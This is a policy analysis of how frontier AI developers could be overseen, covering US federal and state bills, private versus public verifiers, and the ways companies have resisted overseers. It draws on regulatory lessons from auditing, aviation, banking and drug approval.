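The bill would let the Panel, like any member of the public, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the department, although officials would have to review only the reports that developers sent. Loss of control would count as such an incident even if nobody was hurt. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations of the new rules.

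### Whether Washington should overrule the states

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, which would override state law, has drawn opposition since the June draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as the clause's targets. Obernolte wants one national standard that gives developers clear rules. But under the bill as introduced, a state could not add a duty even if the federal rules proved too weak.

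The clause would exempt laws that apply to businesses generally, protect children or govern state purchasing. So a state could still refuse to buy models from any developer that excluded the Panel, which might give the Panel more leverage than a licence would.

On 19 November, Trahan published a revised plan that would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors proposed a similar federal minimum the same day. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that no bill text had followed Trahan's plan. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, also says he would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

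Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have applied to that breach, however, because it covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing.

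### How far Anthropic would let the government go

Anthropic's draft has roughly the same threshold for catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would be the only part of the government able to suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

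Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The June suspension partly supports this argument, because the government did not need a judge's permission first. But the FRONTIER Act would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, although it would let the commerce secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

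Amodei went further in an outline published on 30 November, proposing mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. If Congress adopted the access requirement, METR's arrangement at Anthropic would no longer depend entirely on Anthropic's goodwill.

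None of this is likely to be settled soon. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they may still need Trump's signature, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain. States may move faster, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

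### Licensed private verifiers or a public regulator

The case for private verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who advised on California's November recommendations. In the "regulatory markets" she proposes, the government sets targets, such as a limit on some risk, and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of them, and the government can punish a regulator whose clients miss the target. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a related system of "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

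Supporters argue that companies understand frontier models better than officials do, and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for a new law. Fathom insists in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verifiers should test the models themselves instead of merely checking that a company followed its own procedures, which Fathom compares to auditing paperwork.

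The argument holds only if the government can tell good verifiers from bad ones. That is feasible for common harms, because a verifier whose clients keep having accidents will stand out. It is much harder for catastrophes, since a careless verifier could go for years without one. The FRONTIER Act would let the department revoke an IVO's licence for failed oversight, but it would also protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That protection may be needed to persuade anyone to do the work, but it removes a penalty that a market would normally impose.

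There may also be too few frontier developers to sustain a market for private verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry that hardly exists yet. If five verifiers each had one developer as their only client, losing that client could put a verifier out of business. Fathom itself accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary checks on ordinary harms better than compulsory checks on catastrophic ones.

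Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the first assessments and hand some of them to approved private bodies once a healthy market exists, while keeping the power to step in. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make the National Security Agency the reviewer. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the agency. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

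Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal would go much further. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need government approval before release. A company that refused oversight could lose its right to do business, as an unregistered auditor can.

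A public regulator would have to compete with the laboratories for staff, and a review that expires at a deadline is useful only if the agency can finish it on time. Developers also have reason to worry about political control. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon months before it imposed the June export controls. Even a developer that accepted inspection in principle might not want its inspectors to answer to that administration.

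The government could avoid some of these problems by licensing several private verifiers, assigning them to developers itself, and paying them from a common fund. Fathom reports that Anthropic's June policy framework called for pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. One clause of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this by letting the Commerce Department order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings. The clause leaves unclear whether the department could choose a different IVO to do them.

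Under the FRONTIER Act, the Incident Panel could earn a licence and still never gain access to a frontier developer, because no developer would have to hire it. But the European Commission could appoint the Panel's members as its experts even if a developer objected.

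## How developers resist an overseer they do not accept

A developer that objects to the European Commission's experts can refuse to cooperate and contest any resulting fine in court. Companies facing overseers without the Commission's powers have tried to limit the overseers' access to information and money, damage their reputation and challenge their legal basis. They have also backed friendlier bodies so that the original overseer would not be the only one whose verdict counts.

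| Target | Case | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Facebook closes New York University researchers' accounts, 2021 | Protecting users' privacy | The researchers lost access |
| Money | X sues the Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2023 | Protecting its data | A judge dismissed the suit; X appealed |
| Reputation | OpenAI demands its critics' funding records, 2025 | Finding out whether competitors were behind them | At least one critic handed over nothing |
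| Legal basis | AI investors and executives fund campaigns against state AI laws, 2025–26 | Avoiding a patchwork of rules | States kept passing laws |
| Monopoly | British newspapers set up IPSO, 2014 | Avoiding state control | Most large newspapers stayed out of the officially approved system |

One campaign can hit several targets. OpenAI's demands also threatened its critics' finances and their confidential sources.

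### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, partly to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers used the case to serve subpoenas (legal demands for documents) on nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving one by that October. They included the Future of Life Institute; The Midas Project, whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston; and Encode, a policy group that had worked on California's SB 53 and had three full-time staff.

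OpenAI said it wanted to know whether competitors were behind these groups. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said this raised "legitimate questions" (Goldman 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, accused the critics of dodging questions about "who is really funding them" (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). The suspicion had some basis in at least one case, since Musk had once donated to the Future of Life Institute. Encode and The Midas Project denied that he funded them.

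But the subpoena to Encode asked about much more than Musk. Its nine requests, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, covered all of Encode's funders and all its documents about OpenAI's governance or about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Kwon replied that such requests normally start by asking for "all" documents, and the two sides' lawyers then narrow them. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other rules. One suggestion was that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

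OpenAI got little from the subpoenas. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Johnston avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great". In August 2025 a judge expressed doubts about how much OpenAI was demanding, and *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge blocked further demands about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. A jury threw out Musk's suit in May 2026 (Bennett, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

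The dispute still burdened the critics. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston's group, The Midas Project, had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. When he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute. The group had also used confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for a report on the company, so full compliance could have exposed its sources. The Incident Panel should therefore buy insurance before it publishes anything, and keep as few records of its sources' identities as the law allows.

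### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that reports on harmful content online. In February 2023 it estimated that ten accounts Elon Musk had reinstated on Twitter, now X, would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. X sued CCDH that July, alleging that it had broken X's terms of service by "scraping" posts (copying them with automated software) and had used another organisation's login to search X data held by an analytics company. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars in damages, mostly for lost advertising.

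Judge Breyer (2024) dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* under a California law against suits that aim to suppress speech on public issues. X's lawyers had told the court that the case was about data security, but Breyer concluded that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor* quotes his objection that X wanted damages for harm to its reputation without bringing a defamation claim, which would have required X to show that the Center had published something false.

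X appealed. At a hearing in September 2026, the judges seemed sceptical of its claims, and one doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). They had apparently not ruled by early December. If CCDH wins, the decision will help overseers that publish accurate findings, though a developer could still close their accounts.

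A company can sometimes get rid of an overseer without winning such a case. In August 2024, X sued an advertisers' initiative that set standards for where brands should place their ads. Its parent organisation shut the initiative down within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources.

CCDH has since examined a frontier developer too, X's sister company xAI. It says that xAI's model, Grok, generated three million sexualised images in 11 days. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, now faces possible deportation by the US government over his work. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge dismissed his suit to prevent this because she lacked jurisdiction, though she acknowledged that he might well have valid claims. CCDH's account does not show that X asked the government to act. But having foreign staff exposes an overseer to this kind of government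 action, and good lawyers and accurate reports may not protect it.

### Spending against state laws

Companies can also try to stop an overseer from getting legal powers. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea.

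President Trump tried to do part of this by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump argued in the order that fifty sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups. But the order could not repeal any state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. The argument that state laws interfere with interstate commerce has also looked weaker since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork produced in other states.

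AI investors and executives put money into elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* says the network supports candidates who want a national AI framework. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such super PACs aim to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

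Anthropic, by contrast, partly funded Public First, a rival network that supports stricter regulation. The two networks' largest fight was over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

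Leading the Future did less well in November than its record suggests. Voters elected 41 of the 48 candidates it backed, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The original analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), attributes the super PACs' change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash. Most of Leading the Future's riskier candidates lost, while Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some Democrats see the results as a mandate to act against big technology companies.

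These results could miss the spending's main effect. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, says Leading the Future meant to frighten lawmakers away from regulation. Counting winners and losers doesn't show whether legislators quietly dropped bills to avoid a primary like Bores's.

### The friendlier rival

Companies that say they accept oversight but object to a particular overseer often help create another. Nike preferred the Fair Labor Association, American timber companies started their own forest label, and Gap and Walmart helped found a second factory safety scheme in Bangladesh. The new body usually gives companies more say or requires less of them, and they can then claim that they already have independent oversight.

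A friendlier body can shut out its competitor completely when only one of them can hold the position. In 2012 the PDA Union, which represents pharmacists, sought recognition at the British pharmacy chain Boots. Boots soon signed an agreement with its in-house pharmacists' association, which did not cover pay negotiations but was enough to block the union's application under the law at the time. Some pharmacists then used a separate legal procedure to force a vote on the association, and in 2018 their colleagues voted to end its recognition. In 2019 they voted to have Boots recognise the PDA Union, seven years after it first sought recognition.

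Rival oversight bodies tend to survive alongside each other when each has its own supporters. Universities kept paying the Worker Rights Consortium while clothing brands stayed with the Fair Labor Association. IMPRESS also survived alongside IPSO, but it had so few large members that IPSO's publishers could ignore it.

Competition can raise standards if someone keeps comparing the two bodies and punishing the weaker one. Campaigners did this with the forest labels, and both rulebooks became more demanding. Something similar happened in Hollywood in 1934, when the Catholic Legion of Decency got millions of people to pledge to avoid immoral films. The studios, which had barely enforced their own code, gave a new office power to enforce it, with a $25,000 fine for releasing a film without approval. The Legion kept publishing its own ratings, and studios often cut films to avoid a bad one. But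 stricter rules were not always better, since the code also banned depictions of relationships between black and white people.

Under the White House accord, each AI developer chooses its own auditor, so it can easily arrange a friendlier rival to the Panel. If a hospital's contract required only "an independent evaluator", a developer could satisfy it with a lenient one. The Panel could instead persuade hospitals to set specific conditions, such as that the evaluator be free to publish and receive no funding from the developer. A rival that met those conditions might take work from the Panel, but a developer would find it much harder to control.

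### Constitutional objections to an American mandate

A developer facing a compulsory overseer in the United States would probably go to court, where it would likely argue that the government cannot compel it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Revision Legal's *9th Circuit* explains that the law required more than facts because it made companies describe their policies in the state's terms. A developer could make the same objection to a rule requiring it to publish an opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe.

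The best reply is to require the developer to report facts and leave opinions to the overseer. In November 2026 the same court let California require companies to report their direct greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) reports that the court found that requiring a report on climate-related financial risk was likely unconstitutional, because it forced companies to make subjective predictions on a politically contested issue. By this reasoning, a law could more safely require a developer to disclose its incident logs and test results than to give its view of the danger.

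xAI has tested a similar argument against a California law on disclosing training data. A lower court refused to block the law, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI in November, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported.

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because American law treats them as property and the government must pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing data the government had promised to keep secret. But the company had no such claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure, because it received permission to sell its products in return. A mandate should therefore state in advance what an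 overseer may publish. Usually, an inspector only needs to see a trade secret and can keep it confidential.

The most threatening objection to private overseers is that Congress cannot hand public power to a private body. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, recently used this principle against FINRA, the private regulator that inspired this year's plans for an AI watchdog. FINRA wanted to expel Alpine through a fast procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not do so until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any public official looked at the case. The court let FINRA continue its proceedings and did not strike down its wider role.

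An AI law could meet this objection by letting a private body investigate and recommend while a public official decides. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach to model suspensions, which only the commerce secretary could order. The Supreme Court gave such arrangements some support in 2025, when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company did much of the work under a federal agency's supervision.

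Making the overseer a public body opens it to legal challenges over who can fire its members. The PCAOB, the auditing regulator, faced such a challenge from a small accounting firm it had criticised and a campaign group, the Free Enterprise Fund. The SEC could remove PCAOB members only for good cause, and the president was understood to face the same limit in removing SEC commissioners. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It fixed this by letting the SEC remove members at will, but left all the PCAOB's powers over auditors in place.

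Under the two lines of cases, a private overseer can be independent of the president but needs officials to approve its harshest decisions, while a public one can make those decisions itself but must answer, directly or indirectly, to the president. Developers that fear political interference have reason to worry about both. Requiring published reasons for decisions and allowing quick appeals to a court would partly address this by making it harder for an official to punish a company for its politics.

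### Where developers have a point

Some of the developers' practical objections are sound. Anyone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so a careless overseer could cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and specialists they hire to attack their systems. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements, and using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. But every extra person with access gives spies another target, so an overseer should have to explain why it needs each item.

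Reviewers can also be incompetent, and might delay a useful model over a false alarm or, worse, clear a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to combine specialists from several organisations and to give companies a chance to correct factual errors. They also propose a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from poor ones. Developers should be able to present evidence to such a body, but they can't decide who is competent, since they would benefit from finding every critical reviewer incompetent.

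Developers who complain about conflicting demands are right that these create extra work, but they often exaggerate the conflict. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York will give them 72 hours, so a developer can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. OpenAI's proposal to count federal or EU commitments as compliance would avoid duplicate work, but it is reasonable only where those commitments are at least as strict and someone enforces them. Some conflicts are real. A common reporting form would not have helped Anthropic, which could not satisfy the Defense Department while keeping its limits on military use.

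Fear of losing ground to foreign competitors grew in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a cheaper model that rivalled OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Eastland and Cook reported that David Sacks suggested this was the result of America "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models. How much oversight sets a developer back depends on what it delays. A 30-day review before release could cost a developer a month of sales, but the developer could keep training its next model during the review. An inspection that improved security might even protect the developer's lead by making theft harder.

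Amodei's proposed waiting period before companies use a powerful model to develop its successor would slow development directly, and an American law could not impose the same wait on a laboratory in China. A government that wanted to limit training or internal use in this way would need some agreement with China, or would have to accept a smaller lead in exchange for more time to find dangerous faults.

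## How an overseer keeps or loses legitimacy after it gains standing

An overseer that survives a developer's lawsuits and lobbying can still lose its standing through its own conduct. It may come to depend on the companies it judges, fail to act on what it knows, exceed its powers or get a verdict badly wrong. Overseers with legal powers, expert staff and decades of public trust have made these mistakes.

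### Depending on the company

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed Enron's risky accounting and decided to keep the client, which they thought might one day pay $100 million a year. One of Andersen's experts had objected to some of Enron's methods. After Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

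Clients began leaving after the public learned that Andersen staff had shredded Enron documents. In June 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

A common safeguard would have missed this problem. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. Enron supplied less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was the Houston office's biggest client, and the career of the partner in charge depended heavily on it. An AI evaluator should therefore check how much each of its teams depends on a developer, as well as how much the whole organisation does.

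Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

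The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it relied on Boeing employees to approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. It made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change.

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did. European officials, who had long relied heavily on American approvals, insisted on their own review before they let it fly again.

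Delegation had worked for many earlier aircraft, and every regulator needed the manufacturer's knowledge. Overseers of AI will need the developer's knowledge too. Auditors hired under the White House accord will probably rely a good deal on tests that a developer's own staff ran, so they need a way to find out when those staff have left something out.

### Acting too little, then too much

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, knew a great deal about Credit Suisse before the bank nearly collapsed in March 2023 and the authorities arranged for UBS to take it over. Revill and Illien report that FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022. It found 382 points that required action and rated 113 of them as high or critical risk. FINMA maintained that these figures showed it had exhausted its legal powers.

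The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) partly agrees. It blames the bank's management for the crisis and concludes that FINMA made "ample use" of its supervisory tools. But FINMA repeated some requests for several years and "very rarely issued formal rulings", which would have been easier to enforce. It also lacked some useful powers. FINMA (2024) complained that, unlike its foreign counterparts, it could not impose fines.

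FINMA's most damaging decision was a concession it made in 2017, when it let Credit Suisse's parent company use an accounting "filter" that increased the capital it reported. FINMA expected the filter to add about 8 billion Swiss francs, but by the end of 2019 it was adding 15.3 billion. Without it, the parent company's capital ratio would have fallen to 5 percent by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum, and FINMA would have had to require more capital sooner. The committee considered the filter lawful but inappropriate.

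An overseer that reports how many inspections it does can look busy even if they change nothing. The Incident Panel could instead report how many decisions its recommendations changed, which is similar to the figure Rosenbacke and colleagues want from developers.

During the rescue, by contrast, FINMA wiped out 16.5 billion francs' worth of Credit Suisse bonds under an emergency ordinance that the government had issued the same day. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received some compensation. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful and the ordinance unconstitutional (Walder, 2025, *First stage victory for investors*). FINMA and UBS appealed, and the ruling has no effect until the Federal Supreme Court decides (Mondaq, *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). The appeal was still pending in October 2026 (Bloomberg, *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose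 Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*).

If the ruling stands, FINMA overreached in a case where it had earlier done too little. The first failure may have led to the second, because an overseer that avoids confrontation for years has few options in an emergency except drastic measures that no court has tested. A body with the power to suspend a frontier model could easily end up in the same position.

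### Getting a verdict wrong

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report had no legal power, but many governments changed their laws to climb its ranking of how easy it was to run a company in each country. The 2018 edition placed China 78th. An outside law firm later found that staff had altered the data under pressure from senior officials, and that China should have been 85th. At the time, the Bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the firm's account of her role. The Bank abandoned the report in September 2021.

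Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests products, survived a more dangerous mistake. In January 2007 it announced that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed in a side impact at 38 miles an hour. The US road safety regulator found that the tests had simulated a crash at more than 70 miles an hour. The magazine withdrew the article within two weeks, apologised and asked outside experts to find out what went wrong.

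People could forgive Consumer Reports more easily than the World Bank because its error was honest and it corrected it quickly. The World Bank's investigation came years after the ranking, and the fault lay in how the Bank treated a country it needed. The Panel should still try to avoid the magazine's mistake by having someone else repeat its most serious tests before it publishes the results. It already gives developers thirty days to answer its findings, but a developer that ignores the Panel will not point out the Panel's errors in time.

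### How the FDA turned legal power into accepted authority

An overseer can gain standing by being right, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority over drug companies came from its reputation as well as its legal powers. He defines reputation as what audiences such as doctors, scientists, politicians and the companies themselves believed about the agency's abilities and purposes.

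The FDA had some legal power to begin with. In 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show the agency that a new drug was safe. But an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a fixed time.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the application, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate, which restarted the review period each time. Company representatives complained to her superiors. Kelsey did not know at first that the drug caused severe birth defects, but that became clear in Europe late in 1961, and the company withdrew its application the following March.

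The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal. That October Congress required companies to prove that drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them. Carpenter points out that FDA officials had begun asking for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s, so the law partly confirmed what the agency was already doing. The agency's officials also shaped how companies did research, including the three phases of human trials that are now standard. A company that thought the FDA was wrong about one drug still had reason to stay on good terms with the officials who would review its next one.

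Kelsey's reputation would have been little use if the FDA had lacked the power to keep thalidomide off the market. The Panel has no such power, so it could correctly judge a model dangerous and still not delay its release. A good record may still help the Panel get a mandate later, as the FDA's record helped strengthen its own.

A famous success can also make an overseer too cautious. The public can see the victims of a drug the FDA should have rejected, but rarely notices people who died waiting for one it should have approved sooner. In 1988 AIDS activists protested outside the agency's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the FDA loosened some of its rules. An AI overseer could face similar pressure from patients if it held up a model helping to discover medicines.

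### When approved structures change nothing

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations can also gain legitimacy by adopting structures their society considers proper, such as a safety department or an official procedure. Organisations do this to win acceptance and resources, but the structures may not suit their daily work. When that happens, an organisation keeps the structures separate from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoids inspecting the work too closely in case the gap becomes obvious.

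Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory without testing it, but examples are easy to find. Enron had a 64-page code of ethics while its executives were committing fraud. An AI developer could set up every committee in the White House accord and still make its release decisions outside them. An overseer could likewise create an appeals panel that never changes a verdict. Outsiders should therefore ask what a committee has stopped or changed, not just whether it exists.

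The Indian state of Gujarat had a pollution audit system with strong safeguards on paper, but factories chose and paid their auditors. From 1996, the more polluting factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. The state recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 factories a year, and barred audit firms from checking the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Yet a typical audit cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

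### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to find out what would happen if factories lost control over their auditors. Their two-year trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to stay under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
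- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that factories reported paying under the old system.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

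Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. The changes cut false passes by about 80 percent, to around 6 percent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

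Factories also polluted 28 percent less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audits whom. Factories still pay for audits, but at a fixed price. This suggests that a developer's money is less of a problem if the developer cannot choose who receives it or how much they get.

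The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. The researchers doubted that some would work alone. For example, a factory that still chose its auditor could look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid the bill. Two engineers measuring the same chimney in Gujarat can also expect to get similar numbers, whereas experts examining the same frontier AI model can honestly disagree about whether it is dangerous.

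Evidence from Italy supports the same conclusion. Mayors there used to appoint the auditors who checked their towns' accounts, but in 2011 the government began assigning auditors at random. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) found that towns' finances improved, especially where mayors were most likely to have captured their auditors. The improvement was also larger where the auditors had more expertise, so random assignment may help less when the auditor is independent but poorly qualified.

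### Choosing rules for AI overseers

That trade-off matters for AI because so few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier models. A public body could randomly assign developers to evaluators that had passed a competence test, but with so few available, a developer might often get one it already knew.

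| Question | Weak rule | Stronger rule | Drawback of the stronger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | The developer | A public body, partly at random | May match the wrong skills to the job |
| Who pays? | The developer, at a price it negotiates | A common fund, at a fixed rate | Someone has to make developers contribute |
| Who can dismiss it? | The developer, at any time | A public body, for stated reasons | Bad overseers are harder to remove |
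| What can it see? | Whatever the developer offers | Whatever a law or long contract guarantees | More people hold dangerous secrets |
| Does it publish reasons? | If the developer agrees | Yes, with marked redactions | Some details could help attackers |
| Can a developer appeal? | No, or only after years in court | Yes, to a neutral body with a deadline | Even a quick appeal takes time |
| Can staff change sides? | Whenever they like | After a waiting period | Fewer experts are available |

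Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine audit systems in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They found that government bodies did more of the auditing in industries like nuclear energy, where failures could be severe, checking was costly and intrusive, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated. This does not prove that government auditors do a better job. The researchers recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave audits of security and management to private firms under public supervision. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

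A public majority on an overseer's board would not permanently settle who controls it. FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. But Nguyen and colleagues report concerns that the public governors' interests can shift over time, and the board's priorities with them.

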